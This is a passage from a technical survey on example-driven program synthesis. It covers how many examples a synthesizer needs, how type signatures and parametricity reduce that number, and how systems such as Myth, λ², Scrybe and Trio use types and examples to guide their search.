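Their experiments suggest that the extra examples help. On 16 text-editing tasks, the synthesizer found a correct program in 176 of 512 runs with four random examples. Given the calculated number, about 197 on average, it succeeded in 481 runs. The bound may still be higher than necessary, but four random examples were usually too few for a synthesizer without other knowledge of the task.

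### Trying short programs first

Many synthesizers try short programs first and return the first one that fits. Such a learner can return a bad program only if that program comes before the target in its order. The derivation then works with N in place of |H|, where N is the number of candidates up to and including the target. Longer programs don't matter, even if there are infinitely many of them.

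In the small language, 12 programs have at most one operation, and 4 of these return an integer. If the user wants sum(x), which has one operation, the bound is 55 examples without types and 44 with them, again with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If the shortest correct program had four operations, the bounds would be 104 and 71. Here the length of the target program affects the bound more than the signature does.

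A learner does not know the length of the target in advance. Singhal and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows for this. If the shortest correct program has L symbols from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, then with probability at least 1 − δ the first program that fits has an error of at most

(1/m)(L·ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ))

The proof divides the allowed failure probability δ among all possible lengths, giving each length ℓ a share proportional to 1/ℓ². This division introduces the L² in the formula.

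Wang and colleagues calculated how many examples are enough for one of their synthesizers, with and without its preference for simple programs. The synthesizer first considers programs without conditionals, then programs with one, then programs with two. For one task that needed no conditional, 213 examples were enough to choose among the simplest programs, compared with about 1,300 when one conditional was allowed and 2,400 when two were. Across all the tasks that needed no conditional, allowing one added 1,166 examples on average. These figures are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so the synthesizer might have succeeded with fewer.

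For a learner of this kind, types reduce the number of examples needed only if they rule out a wrong program that fits the examples and comes before the target. For instance, the signature list → integer does not rule out length(x) when the user wants sum(x).

### Types and priors in bits

A learner's preference for some programs over others is a prior, the probability it gives each candidate before it receives any examples. A probability p corresponds to −log2(p) bits, so 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits. If the learner gives all 1,250 four-operation programs the same probability, each corresponds to log2 1,250 ≈ 10.3 bits. The signature list → integer leaves 31 programs, which reduces this to log2 31 ≈ 5.0 bits each.

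The signature therefore supplies about 5.3 bits of information about the target, but the example [0, 2] → 2 also rules out every program that the signature rules out. Six programs remain after the example, with or without the signature, so the typed and untyped learners both need another 2.6 bits to single out one. The example supplies 7.7 bits to the untyped learner and 2.4 bits to the typed one, which already has the other 5.3 from the signature.

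The same holds for priors that favour some programs over others. When an example arrives, the learner gives probability zero to every program that doesn't fit it and scales up the other probabilities so that they add to 1. A type check can do the same before any example arrives. If none of the programs it excludes would have fitted the examples, the learner ends up with the same probabilities with or without the type check.

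A type signature reduces the information needed from examples when it excludes a program that would have fitted them. If max(price, minimum) and max(price, month) are equally probable and both fit, separate types for money and months save one bit by excluding the second. In the four-operation case, the polymorphic signature list of a → integer also saves one bit for a user who wants the length of a list, because it leaves three of the six programs that fit [0, 2] → 2.

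### Keeping the target in the space

All these savings depend on the target staying in the space, a condition that Morel and colleagues also state. If H contains no correct program, the learner may find nothing that fits the examples or may return a wrong program that happens to fit them. The bound still limits the probability that a bad program fits many random examples, but the learner may have no good program to return.

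Cropper and Tourret (2019), in *Logical reduction of metarules*, show how easily a learner can lose its target. To define a father as a male parent, a learner needs

father(A, B) ← parent(A, B), male(A)

This rule has the form P(A, B) ← Q(A, B), R(A). One common method for removing redundant metarules deletes this metarule if the set also contains P(A, B) ← Q(A, B), because the shorter metarule logically implies the longer one. The learner can still define a father as a parent, but can no longer require that the parent be male.

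They tested the effect on eight tasks, each of which was to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones by features of their carriages. The learner, Metagol, received ten training examples per task and one of four sets of metarules. The sets came from three ways of removing redundancy: subsumption, entailment (the method that deletes the metarule for fathers) and derivation, which keeps any metarule the learner can't rebuild by chaining others.

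| Set of metarules | Number of metarules | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3 | 73% |
| Subsumption | 8 | 80% |
| Derivation, at most two conditions per rule | 9 | 100% |
| Derivation | 12 | 88% |

Removing the three longest metarules from the derivation set raised accuracy from 88% to 100%. The entailment set was the smallest and gave the worst result. The number of examples was the same throughout, so the size of the space does not predict accuracy on its own.

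The experiment can't show whether a smaller space reduces the need for examples, however, because Cropper and Tourret stopped each run after ten minutes and counted every test example as failed if Metagol had found no program by then. At least part of the improvement from 88% to 100% may therefore come from faster search. A type system that is too strict could cause the same kind of loss as the entailment set, by excluding the correct program along with the wrong ones.

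### Experiments that vary the space or the examples

Padhi and colleagues measured how the size of the space affects the number of examples needed, but they varied the grammar, not the types. A grammar specifies which operations a program may use and how it may combine them. The tasks were to find loop invariants, which are conditions that stay true every time a loop repeats and help prove a program correct. In each round, the synthesizer proposes a candidate, and a checker either proves it correct or returns a counterexample. The synthesizer adds the counterexample to its examples and tries again, so the number of rounds measures how many examples it needed.

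They recorded how many rounds one synthesizer, LoopInvGen, took on 180 problems with six grammars, ranging from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. When they compared successful runs on the same problem, the richer grammar was slower in 65% of pairs. Of these slower cases, 67% took the same number of rounds, 27% took more and 6% took fewer. Most of the slowdown therefore came from search alone, but in over a quarter of the slower cases the synthesizer also needed more examples.

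On one problem, LoopInvGen took 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a grammar that could compare integers but not add them, and 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest grammar. The time grew more than 200-fold, while the number of rounds grew less than fivefold. With only equalities, LoopInvGen found no solution because the grammar was too weak.

The extra candidates in the richer grammars were well-typed, so they were the kind that can increase the number of examples a learner needs, but the number of rounds usually did not change. The checker returns inputs on which the current candidate fails, and these are more informative than random inputs, so the comparison does not directly test the finite-class bound.

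Few experiments vary the number of examples both with and without types. Morel and colleagues found that typed and untyped versions of Metagol were equally accurate, but they gave their learners one, two or ten examples depending on the experiment and never varied the number within a task.

Grouwstra (2020), in *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example*, found that a neural network given type information while building functional programs was more accurate than one without it, even when the two had similar numbers of parameters. But the number of examples per task was fixed here too, and the dataset contained only 259 functions of at most three operations, divided among training, validation and testing. Grouwstra warns that the dataset's small size may have limited how well the networks generalized. Types could have improved accuracy by excluding wrong programs that fitted the examples,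 or by helping the network rank the right program higher. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of examples would show whether the network with type information needs fewer to reach the same accuracy.

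## What a polymorphic signature says about behaviour

Like separate types for money and months, a polymorphic signature excludes wrong programs that would fit the examples, so fewer examples are needed, but nobody has to define extra types. A function that has to work on elements of every type can't examine those elements, so its output on one list can determine its output on many others.

### Types with one or two inhabitants

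Suppose a user wants a function of type a → a, where a can be any type. No operation works on values of every type, so the function can't change its input or build a new value. It can only return its input. The identity function is therefore the only function of this type, and a synthesizer can return it without any examples. By contrast, infinitely many functions have the type integer → integer.

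The general principle is parametricity, which means a polymorphic function behaves the same way whatever type its variable stands for. John Reynolds proved a precise version, the abstraction theorem, in 1983. Wadler used it in *Theorems for free!* (1989) to derive facts about functions from their types alone.

The method treats each type as a relation, a set of pairs of values that count as matching. Two integers match only if they are equal. Two lists match if they have the same length and their elements match position by position. Two functions match if they turn matching inputs into matching outputs. A type variable can stand for any relation between any two types. The theorem states that a polymorphic function matches itself for every choice of these relations.

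For f of type a → a, take any value v and choose the relation in which v matches v and no other pair matches. Since f turns matching inputs into matching outputs, f(v) has to match f(v), which is true only if f(v) = v.

A function f of type a → a → a takes two values of the same type and returns one of that type. Matching arguments must give matching results, so if the only matching pairs are (u, u) and (v, v), f(u, v) must be u or v. The choice can't depend on the values. Suppose f(u, v) = u for two different values u and v, and let u′ and v′ be any other two values, perhaps of another type. If the only matching pairs are (u, u′) and (v, v′), then f(u′, v′) must match f(u, v), which is u, so f(u′, v′) = u′.

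There are therefore exactly two functions of this type, one that always returns its first argument and one that always returns its second. Pistone and Tranchini (2019), in *The Yoneda Reduction of Polymorphic Types (extended version)*, reach such counts differently, using rules that replace a polymorphic type with an equivalent one without type variables. Their rules turn a → a → a into a type with two values.

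The example f(1, 2) = 2 distinguishes the two functions, while f(1, 1) = 1 fits both. There are exactly two only if no value belongs to every type, a condition that Meyer, Mitchell and colleagues (1987) discuss in *Empty Types in Polymorphic Lambda Calculus*. In many languages a program that runs forever has every type, because it never returns a value of the wrong type. This makes little difference to a learner here, since a program that never finishes fits no example.

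### Functions from lists to lists

For any function f of type list of a → list of a, Wadler derives the equation

map(g, f(x)) = f(map(g, x))

for every list x and every function g on its elements. It makes no difference whether one applies g to each element before or after f. For instance, one can reverse the letters a, b, c and then replace each by its numerical character code, or replace them first and then reverse. Both orders give [99, 98, 97].

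The equation fails for a function that removes odd numbers. Removing the odd numbers from [1, 2, 3] and then adding one to each element gives [3], while adding one first and then removing the odd numbers gives [2, 4]. This is consistent with the theorem, because the function has to inspect the numbers and so has the narrower type list of integers → list of integers.

The equation also makes it possible to work out f on every list of length 3 from its output on [1, 2, 3]. That output can contain only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. To see why, let g leave these three numbers alone and change every other number. Then map(g, x) leaves the input as it was, so by the equation it also leaves the output as it was, which would be false if the output contained any other number. Now take any list [p, q, s] and let g turn 1 into p, 2 into q and 3 into s. The equation gives

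f([p, q, s]) = map(g, f([1, 2, 3]))

If f([1, 2, 3]) = [3, 2, 1], then f([p, q, s]) = [s, q, p], whatever the elements are.

If the user also knows that f keeps the length of the list, then on lists of length 3 each output position copies one of the three input positions, so f has 3³ = 27 possible behaviours. Without the polymorphic type, f could send each of the 27 length-3 lists over a three-letter alphabet to any of the 27, which gives 27²⁷ possible behaviours.

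| Length n | Functions over a three-letter alphabet that keep length n | Behaviours of f: list of a → list of a that keep length n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 |
| 2 | 387,420,489 | 4 |
| 3 | about 4.4 × 10^38 | 27 |
| 4 | about 3.9 × 10^154 | 256 |

One example with distinct elements, [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1], is enough to identify one of the 27 behaviours. Without the signature, an example restricts a function on only one list, so a learner that allowed every function would need an example for each of the 27 lists over the alphabet, as in Padhi and colleagues' worst case.

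Repeated elements make an example less informative. The pair [1, 1, 2] → [2, 1, 1] leaves four of the 27 behaviours possible, because each 1 in the output could be a copy of either 1 in the input. The pair [1, 1, 1] → [1, 1, 1] leaves all 27 possible.

Osera's four pairs are consistent with both reversing a list and sorting it in descending order. The signature list of a → list of a rules out sorting before the learner gets any examples, because sorting has to compare elements, which a function of this type cannot do. With this signature, the four pairs determine what f does on every list of up to three elements.

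The drop from 10^38 to 27 exaggerates what a real synthesizer gains, because most of those 10^38 functions have no short program. For a learner that tries short programs first, the gain depends on how many short, wrong programs fit the examples. One such program sorts the list in descending order, if the library contains a sorting operation. Another subtracts each element from 4, which also turns [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1] but turns [5, 1, 4] into [−1, 3, 0]. The polymorphic signature excludes both programs.

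However, a polymorphic signature does not connect a function's behaviour on lists of different lengths. Reversing a list and swapping its first and last elements give the same result on every list of up to three elements. On [1, 2, 3, 4], the first gives [4, 3, 2, 1] and the second gives [4, 2, 3, 1]. A second example that reverses [1, 2, 3, 4] would rule out the swap, but it would also fit a program that reverses lists of up to four elements and returns longer ones unchanged. No finite set of examples covers every length, so the learner still needs a preference for simple programs.

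### One test for each length

Parametricity also reduces the number of tests needed to compare two programs. QuickCheck, a tool that generates random tests for Haskell programs, would normally compare two implementations of reverse on many lists of numbers. Bernardy, Jansson and Claessen (2010) proved in *Testing Polymorphic Properties* that a single list, [1, 2, …, n], is enough for each length n. If the two implementations agree on it, they agree on every list of that length, whatever the type of the elements.

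A program that fits an example agrees with the target on that input, so the same result applies to synthesis. For a function of this type, a user giving one example of a given length can't do better than a list of distinct elements.

The general method replaces the type variable with one concrete type, whose values label the ways the function could obtain an element. For example, filter(p, x) keeps the elements of x that satisfy the condition p. It can obtain elements only from x, so the labels are X1, X2 and so on, one for each position. The tester runs both implementations on [X1, …, Xn] for each length n and each condition p on the labels.

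For map(g, x), where g turns values of type a into values of type b, the only way to obtain a value of type b is to apply g to an element of the list x. The labels for b are therefore F(X1), F(X2) and so on, where F(X1) stands for g applied to X1. With the list elements and g fixed, only the length of the list varies. In the announcement *Testing polymorphic properties with QuickCheck*, Bernardy notes that the more polymorphic a function is, the fewer test arguments are left to vary.

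Labels also make a failed test easier to understand. For example, one false claim is that filtering a list and then applying g to each element gives the same result as applying g first and then filtering. A random test might refute it with the list [3], a g that always returns 1, and a condition that only 1 satisfies. The labelled test uses the list [X1] and a condition that only F(X1), the label for the result of applying g to X1, satisfies. This shows that the claim fails when an element satisfies the condition only after g is applied.

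The savings in tests can be large when a function takes an operation as an argument. For example, a function might use any associative operation to combine the first element of a list, then the first two, then the first three and so on. An earlier result showed that testing this function on a type with three values is enough. There are 113 associative operations on three values, so trying every combination takes 113 · 3^n tests for lists of length n, or 27,459 when n = 5. The earlier work also found that most of these tests are irrelevant and that the number needed grows with the square of n, whereas Bernardy and colleagues need only one test per length.

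### From examples to constraints

Wadler's equation covers every possible function g, which makes it awkward for a computer to check. Mulleners, Jeuring and Heeren (2024), in *Example-Based Reasoning about the Realizability of Polymorphic Programs*, avoid this by separating the structure of a list from its contents. They represent a list as a length, which they call its shape, and a function that assigns an element to each position. The list [A, B, C] has length 3, with A at position 0, B at position 1 and C at position 2. Data types that have such a representation, including trees and pairs of lists, are called containers.

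Two functions, u and c, are enough to describe any f of type list of a → list of a. The function u gives the output length for each input length, and c gives the input position from which each output element is copied.

| Function | Output length for input length n | Input position copied to output position i |
|---|---|---|
| reverse | n | n − 1 − i |
| tail | n − 1 | i + 1 |

An example x → y constrains u and c. The shape constraint is that u maps the length of x to the length of y. The position constraint is that c maps each position in y to a position in x that holds the same element. The example [1, 2, 3] → [3, 2, 1] gives u(3) = 3 and, for inputs of length 3, c(0) = 2, c(1) = 1 and c(2) = 0. The example [1, 1] → [1] gives u(2) = 1 and allows c(0) to be either 0 or 1.

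Each list has finitely many positions, so a program can write out all these alternatives and pass them to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. If they have no solution, no function of the given type fits the examples.

A single example has no solution only when its output contains an element missing from its input, as in [1, 2] → [2, 3]. Several examples can also conflict with one another. Suppose a user wants to sort a list and remove duplicates but gives the signature list of a → list of a. The examples [A, A] → [A] and [A, B] → [A, B] require u(2) to be both 1 and 2. The examples [A, B] → [A, B] and [B, A] → [A, B] require c(0) to be both 0 and 1.

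These checks are most useful on unfinished programs. Suppose a synthesizer is searching for reverse and considers programs of the form map(h, x), where h is still unknown. On the example [A, B, C] → [C, B, A], map returns [h(A), h(B), h(C)], so h must send A to C, B to B and C to A. But h has type a → a, and C does not occur in its input A, so no such h exists. The synthesizer can reject every program of this form without trying any of them. If the list were [1, 2, 3] and h could use integer operations, h(k) = 4 − k would meet all three requirements, and the synthesizer might return map(h, x) with this h.

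Mulleners and colleagues apply the same method to folds. A fold works through a list from right to left and combines each element with the result for the elements after it. For sum, the combining function is addition. The examples tail([A, B, C]) = [B, C] and tail([D, E]) = [E] show that tail is not a fold. If it were, some function h would have to produce [B, C] from A and tail([B, C]). The second example shows that tail drops the first element of any two-element list, so tail([B, C]) is [C]. Neither A nor [C] contains B, so h can't return [B, C]. This argument holds only if h has no other access to the original list. If h could read the whole list, any list function could be written as a fold.

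The evaluation used 16 polymorphic functions from Haskell's standard library, and the solver determined whether each one is a fold. Twelve are folds. The other four, including tail and the function that drops the last element, are not. Each function had 4 to 10 examples, written by hand to cover every list length the recursion passes through. Without this coverage, the method does not guarantee an answer for folds. The solver took between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds per function.

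Mulleners and colleagues then removed every second example. The solver still finished in under a second for 15 of the 16 functions, but it did not finish for unzip, which splits a list of pairs into two lists. The solver had already run out of time with the standard representation of a pair of lists, so the researchers had to number the positions of both lists in a single sequence.

At a tenth of a second per check, testing 10,000 unfinished programs would take about 17 minutes. Mulleners and colleagues consider the method fast enough to give feedback to programmers, or to choose a recursion pattern at the start of a search, but too slow to use throughout one. They measured the time per check but did not compare a synthesizer with and without the method, so the experiment does not show how many fewer examples a synthesizer would need with it.

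A later tool, Taxi, does not use the solver. *Hole Refinements for Polymorphic Type-and-Example Driven Synthesis* (Mulleners, Jeuring and Swierstra, 2026) describes a procedure that always terminates and reports that it outperforms the earlier one. Taxi turns each example into a general rule, so [1, 2, 3] → [2, 3] becomes [x, y, z] → [y, z] for all x, y and z.

In their main illustration, a user wants to remove the first element of a list and gives two examples, [1, 2, 3] → [2, 3] and [4, 5] → [5]. They list six first steps that the type allows and show that the examples leave only one:

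- Reversing the list gives the wrong output on the first example.
- Applying a function to each element with map can't shorten the list.
- Using filter would require a condition that rejects 1 but accepts 2 and 3, and a condition on elements of unknown type can't distinguish them.
- Returning a constant list fails because the program can't produce 2 and 3 without taking them from the input.
- A fold fails for the reason already given for tail.
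- Splitting the list into its first element and the rest is always possible, and returning the rest completes the program.

### Equality, ordering and concrete types

Many useful functions have to compare elements. Sorting needs an ordering, and removing duplicates needs a test for equality. Wadler treats the test as an extra argument, which gives sorting the type (a → a → truth value) → list of a → list of a. The equation for map then holds only if g preserves the result of the test. For equality, g has to turn different elements into different elements, and for an ordering, g has to keep elements in the same order.

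If f can test its elements for equality or order, an example fixes its behaviour on fewer lists. With an equality test, f may treat [1, 1, 2] differently from [1, 2, 3]. Lists of length 3 then fall into five patterns: one with all elements different, three with exactly one equal pair, and one with all elements equal. With an ordering, there are 13 patterns: six without ties, six with one tie, and one with all elements equal.

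Within each pattern, f still has to copy its output from the input. If f keeps the length of the list, there are 3³ = 27 ways to do this when the elements are all different, 2³ = 8 when two are equal, and one when all are equal. With an equality test, f therefore has 27 · 8³ = 13,824 possible behaviours on lists of length 3. With an ordering, it has 27⁶ · 8⁶, or about 10¹⁴.

| What f can do with the elements | Kinds of list it can distinguish at length 3 | Behaviours that keep length 3 |
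|---|---|---|
| Copy them | 1 | 27 |
| Copy them and test equality | 5 | 13,824 |
| Copy them and compare their order | 13 | about 10^14 |
| Anything, over a three-letter alphabet | 27 | about 4.4 × 10^38 |

One example is enough to determine how f reverses lists of length 3. To determine how it sorts them, a learner with no other preference needs 12 examples, one for each pattern except the one in which all elements are equal. Knowing more about the input can reduce this number. Bernardy and colleagues consider inserting an element into a list of length n already in strictly ascending order. The element could go in n + 1 places, and n + 1 tests are enough.

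These savings also depend on the signature showing when f compares values. The language Miranda had an equality test that worked on every type and did not appear in signatures. Wadler shows that parametricity fails there, since it would imply that x = y exactly when g(x) = g(y), for every function g. In Haskell, a function that compares elements has a signature such as "list of a → list of a, for any a with an equality test", and a weaker version of the theorem holds for it. Parametricity also fails if a program can inspect types while it runs. A function of type a → a could then add one to integers and return everything else unchanged.

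Unlimited recursion also weakens the theorem, because a computation may never finish. Wadler's equation then holds only for functions g that give no result when the computation of their input never finishes. Bernardy and colleagues assume that the functions they test always finish, have no side effects and use no infinite data, and argue that this is usually reasonable in testing.

With a concrete type such as list of integers → list of integers, the effect disappears. Integers match only if they are equal, so the theorem guarantees only that equal inputs give equal outputs. The signature list of a → integer lies in between. The output can depend only on the length of the list, so the example [0, 2] → 2 means that f returns 2 for every list of two elements, but it doesn't determine the output for other lengths. A user who wants the sum has to use the concrete signature, and then each example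 restricts f on only one input.

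## How a search uses types to build programs

A concrete signature such as list of integers → integer rarely gives a learner much information that the examples don't, but it can save a lot of computation. How much it saves depends on when the synthesizer uses the types. The synthesizer can build every candidate and then type-check each one, or it can use the types to choose which candidates to build.

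### Building only well-typed programs

Osera counted the candidates in a small lambda calculus with one basic type, T, and two constants of that type. A term's size is the number of its parts, including the type written next to each argument.

| Closed terms of size 15 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 11,084,176 |
| Well-typed | 1,439,481 |
| Of type T → T | 6,205 |
| Of type T → T and in normal form | 1,489 |

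A synthesizer that checks types only after building terms has to build all 11 million to find the 6,205 of type T → T. A synthesizer can avoid most of this work by using the typing rule for f(e) in reverse. If it needs a value of type B, it can choose a function f of type A → B and then look for an argument of type A. The place for the argument is a typed hole, an unfinished part of a program marked with the type of expression that must fill it.

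The search goes as follows:

1. Start with one hole whose type is the signature.
2. Pick a hole. If it needs a function from A to B, write a function definition, name its input and leave a hole of type B for the body.
3. Otherwise, choose a value or an operation whose result has the type of the hole. Make a new typed hole for each argument the operation takes.
4. Repeat until no holes are left, then run the program on the examples. If it fails, go back and make a different choice.

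In the small list language, a search for a program of type list → integer starts by naming the input x and leaving a hole of type integer. The hole can become 0, succ(□), length(□) or sum(□), where □ marks a new hole. If length fills the hole, the new hole has type list and can become x, tail(□) or reverse(□). The search never builds tail(length(x)) or any longer program that contains it.

Osera proves that this kind of type-directed search produces every well-typed term and no others. Generating terms first and checking their types afterwards leaves the same candidates, so both methods need the same number of examples.

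A typed search can still waste time on holes that nothing can fill. Suppose a library contains an operation that turns a date into an integer, but nothing that produces a date. The search can choose this operation for an integer hole and then have no way to fill its date argument. This is a smaller instance of the type inhabitation problem.

### Normal forms in the search

A search that builds only normal forms avoids many roundabout programs, such as one that defines the identity function and immediately applies it to 0.

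Osera's method divides expressions into those that create a value, such as constants and function definitions, and those that use one, such as variables and applications. The function in an application must come from the group that uses values. The search can therefore apply a named function but cannot define a new one and apply it directly, so it never builds a program with a step that evaluation could simplify. This reduces the number of terms of type T → T from 6,205 to 1,489.

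Another restriction applies to holes that need a function. If map needs a function from integers to integers, the search could supply succ or write out "take n and return succ(n)", which does the same thing. Myth always writes out the definition, so it has only one possible step at such a hole. Any function can be written this way, so the restriction rules out no behaviour, but it makes the programs slightly longer.

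Normal forms do not remove every duplicate. For example, reversing a list twice returns the original list, but the typing rules do not capture this because they do not describe what reverse does.

### Myth and the stutter function

The search described so far uses the examples only after it has finished a program. Older systems used examples more directly. Thesys and its successors derived recursive programs from them by recognizing a fixed set of patterns, while Escher (2013) tried arbitrary recursive calls in an untyped language. Myth, which Osera and Steve Zdancewic published in 2015, attaches examples as well as types to the holes. Later work treats such examples as refinement types, the kind of specification that the synthesizer Synquid uses.

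Osera illustrates Myth with stutter, a function that repeats each element of a list. The user supplies the signature list → list and three examples:

- [] → []
- [0] → [0, 0]
- [1, 0] → [1, 1, 0, 0]

Myth treats a list as either empty or x : rest, where x is the first element and rest is the shorter list that follows it. It begins with stutter(l) = □, where the hole has type list. Each example supplies a value for l and the output the hole must produce. One output is empty and the other two are not, so Myth can't yet write down any part of the output. It also can't use l as the whole body, because that fails on [0].

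Myth therefore splits on l. The example with the empty input goes into one branch, which can return []. The other two examples go into the branch where l is x : rest. Both their outputs begin with an element, so Myth writes □ : □, with one hole for a number and one for the rest of the output. The rest of each output also begins with an element, so Myth fills the second hole the same way and gets □ : □ : □.

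| Hole | Type | Needed when x = 0 and rest = [] | Needed when x = 1 and rest = [0] | Filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First element | number | 0 | 1 | x |
| Second element | number | 0 | 1 | x |
| Remaining list | list | [] | [0, 0] | stutter(rest) |

The first hole's type excludes l, rest and stutter(rest) because they are lists. It allows x, 0, succ(x) and infinitely many other numbers, but the examples exclude all of these except x.

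Myth tries stutter(rest) in the last hole. It can't run stutter because the function isn't finished, so it looks up the outputs in the user's examples. These are [] for [] and [0, 0] for [0], as the hole requires. The finished program returns [] for an empty list and x : x : stutter(rest) for any other list.

### Refinement trees

The types and examples determine some of these steps, such as writing □ : □, while others are guesses. Myth works out the determined steps first, along with the possible splits, and stores them in a refinement tree. Each node is an unfinished program with its remaining holes, their types and their examples. Myth then guesses fillings for the holes and builds a complete program from the ones that fit.

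Myth limits the size of the expressions it splits on, because otherwise the tree could be infinite. It also limits the number of nested splits to keep the tree small. For stutter, Osera begins with no splits allowed, so the tree contains only stutter(l) = □, and no guess fits. With one split allowed, the tree contains the unfinished program from the table.

The main benefit is that the guesses are small. The finished stutter program has size 11, but Myth only has to try expressions up to size 3. It can also fill each hole separately and stop work on a hole as soon as something fits. If each of three holes had 100 possible fillings, checking them separately would take at most 300 attempts, while trying every combination could take a million. The tradeoff is that Myth may not return the smallest program that fits, although Osera reports that it usually does.

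Splits are the slowest part of the search, because Myth has no way to determine in advance which ones will help. It therefore rejects any split that sends every example into the same branch. This also prevents it from splitting twice on the same value, since the second split would send all the examples in a branch the same way. But it also means Myth cannot split on a list if it has only one example.

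### Examples for the recursive calls

Myth needs all three examples to synthesize stutter. With only [] → [] and [0] → [0, 0], it returns a smaller, incorrect program that puts the first element in front of the whole input. This works for [0] but turns [1, 0] into [1, 1, 0]. The program has the required type, and even the polymorphic signature list of a → list of a would allow it, but the third example rules it out. Osera finds that two more examples, for [2, 1, 0] and [3, 2, 1, 0], would add work without changing the result.

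Removing the middle example instead leaves [] → [] and [1, 0] → [1, 1, 0, 0]. The intended program fits both, but to check its recursive call on [1, 0], Myth has to look up stutter([0]). The user has not supplied that answer, so Myth rejects the call. A simpler program that returns [1, 1, 0, 0] for every non-empty list also fits both examples.

Myth therefore requires trace completeness: the examples must also cover the inputs of the recursive calls. An example for a list of n elements needs n more examples, one for each shorter list obtained by repeatedly dropping the first element. For a program that computes the length of a list, a user who supplies [1, 2, 3] → 3 must also supply [2, 3] → 2, [3] → 1 and [] → 0.

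This requirement is awkward for a user who has only a few examples, because records of real inputs and outputs are unlikely to include all the shorter versions of each input. The user can write the missing examples by hand, but has to know which argument gets smaller in the recursive call. If a function takes two natural numbers and the user doesn't know which one shrinks, covering the input (3, 2) and every smaller pair takes 12 examples. Osera acknowledges that the requirement can greatly increase the number of examples needed, and that having to anticipate how the program will work partly defeats the purpose of a synthesizer.

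Myth needs extra examples to check recursive calls, even when those examples rule out no plausible alternative. This requirement has little to do with sample complexity as the finite-class bound describes it.

Myth's benchmark suite consists of small functions on booleans, natural numbers, lists and trees, such as appending two lists, dropping the first n elements of a list or inserting a number into a sorted tree. Later researchers reused these tasks, often to show that their methods could solve them without trace-complete examples.

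### Examples for the arguments of map and fold

Also in 2015, *Synthesizing Data Structure Transformations from Input-Output Examples* (Feser, Chaudhuri and Dillig) introduced λ², which builds programs mainly from map, filter, folds and similar functions. The user supplies only examples, and λ² infers the type from them. It keeps a queue of unfinished programs, gives each a score that is generally lower for simpler programs, and always works on the one with the lowest score. The first complete program to leave the queue and fit the examples therefore has the lowest score of any program that fits them.

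When λ² tries map, it works out what the function passed to map would have to do. The example [1, 2] → [3, 4] requires a function that turns 1 into 3 and 2 into 4, and these pairs become the examples for a smaller synthesis problem. λ² rejects map for [1, 1] → [2, 3] because no function can turn 1 into both 2 and 3. For filter, the example [1, 2, 3] → [2] requires a condition that is true of 2 and false of 1 and 3.

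A left fold goes through a list from left to right and combines the result so far with the next element. Suppose the user wants to reverse a list and supplies the four pairs that Osera also uses: [] → [], [0] → [0], [0, 1] → [1, 0] and [0, 1, 2] → [2, 1, 0]. The first pair gives the starting value, []. Each later pair, together with the one before it, gives an example for the combining function:

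| Result so far | Next element | New result |
|---|---|---|
| [] | 0 | [0] |
| [0] | 1 | [1, 0] |
| [1, 0] | 2 | [2, 1, 0] |

Putting the next element in front of the result fits all three rows, and λ² finds this function in 0.01 seconds.

This method also works best when the user supplies examples for shorter lists. Without [0, 1] → [1, 0], λ² could not derive the last two rows. But it would still combine functions and test each finished program on the examples it has, so a missing example may slow the search without making λ² reject the right program.

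Feser and colleagues tested λ² on 41 tasks involving lists, trees and nested structures. It solved each task within ten minutes, with a median time of 0.43 seconds. One of the researchers wrote the examples, with a median of four per task. Repeating each element of a list, the same task as stutter, took three examples and 0.11 seconds. λ² took four examples and 84 seconds to find a program for the Cartesian product, which forms every combination of one element from each of several lists. Barron and Strachey had published the same program in 1966.

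They then replaced the hand-written examples with random ones and counted how many λ² needed to find the right program in 90% of trials. The median rose from four to eight. Checking whether a list contains a given element took 88 random examples instead of 8, because a random list rarely contains a random element, so the answer in most examples was "no". For a few tasks, including removing duplicates, even 100 random examples were not enough. The types stayed the same, so the choice of examples accounts for the difference.

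### Running unfinished programs

Feser and colleagues had to write rules by hand for map, filter and each kind of fold. A synthesizer called Smyth (2020) made it possible to derive examples from a function's own definition, and Scrybe extended this to any function the user supplies. *Program Synthesis Using Example Propagation* (Mulleners, Jeuring and Heeren, 2022) describes how Scrybe runs an unfinished program as far as it can. If h is unknown, map(h, [0, 1, 2]) runs until it becomes [h(0), h(1), h(2)]. Comparing this with the required output [0, 2, 4] shows that h must turn 0 into 0, 1 into 2 and 2 into 4.

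Some functions leave too many possible values for a hole. If sum(□) has to equal 0, the hole could be [], [0], [0, 0] or a list of zeros of any length. Scrybe stops trying to derive examples after a fixed number of recursive calls and continues the search without them. If it later fills the hole with map(h, x), the list must have the same length as x, so Scrybe can again derive examples, this time for h.

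The user chooses which functions Scrybe may use, and this choice can change the program it returns. When the task is to repeat each element of a list, Scrybe returns a fold if the user allows folds, or interleave(x, x) if the user allows a function that interleaves two lists.

Mulleners and colleagues tested Scrybe on 57 list and tree tasks from Myth and λ². By their tables, it solved 50, with a median time of 16 milliseconds. It exceeded the five-second limit on five, and they could not easily express the other two in its language. Scrybe took 0.45 seconds on the Cartesian product, compared with 84 for λ², but the comparison is unfair because Scrybe's user had already narrowed the choice of functions for each task.

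### Recursion without the extra examples

*Inductive Synthesis of Structurally Recursive Functional Programs from Non-recursive Expressions* (Lee and Cho, 2023) introduced Trio, which does not require trace-complete examples. For each example, Trio first collects what Lee and Cho call blocks, which are expressions that give the right output without recursion or case splits. It then uses the blocks to test unfinished recursive programs.

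Their illustration is multiplication, with addition available and three examples: (0, 1) → 0, (1, 2) → 2 and (2, 1) → 2. Suppose Trio is considering a program that returns 0 when x is 0 and otherwise returns

add(mul(x − 1, y), □)

For the input (2, 1), Trio replaces each recursive call with the body of the program until no calls are left. This gives add(add(x − 2, □), □), where x − 2 is 0. One of the blocks for this example is add(add(x − 2, y), y), so the unfinished program can still work if the hole is y. If no block had matched, Trio would have discarded the program. Myth would have needed the answer to mul(1, 1), which is not among the examples.

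Trio also removes duplicates that normal forms miss. It runs small expressions on the example inputs and keeps only one from each group whose outputs match on every input. Which expressions count as duplicates therefore depends on the examples. On the single input [0, 2], length(x) and sum(x) both return 2, so a search using this method would keep only one of them.

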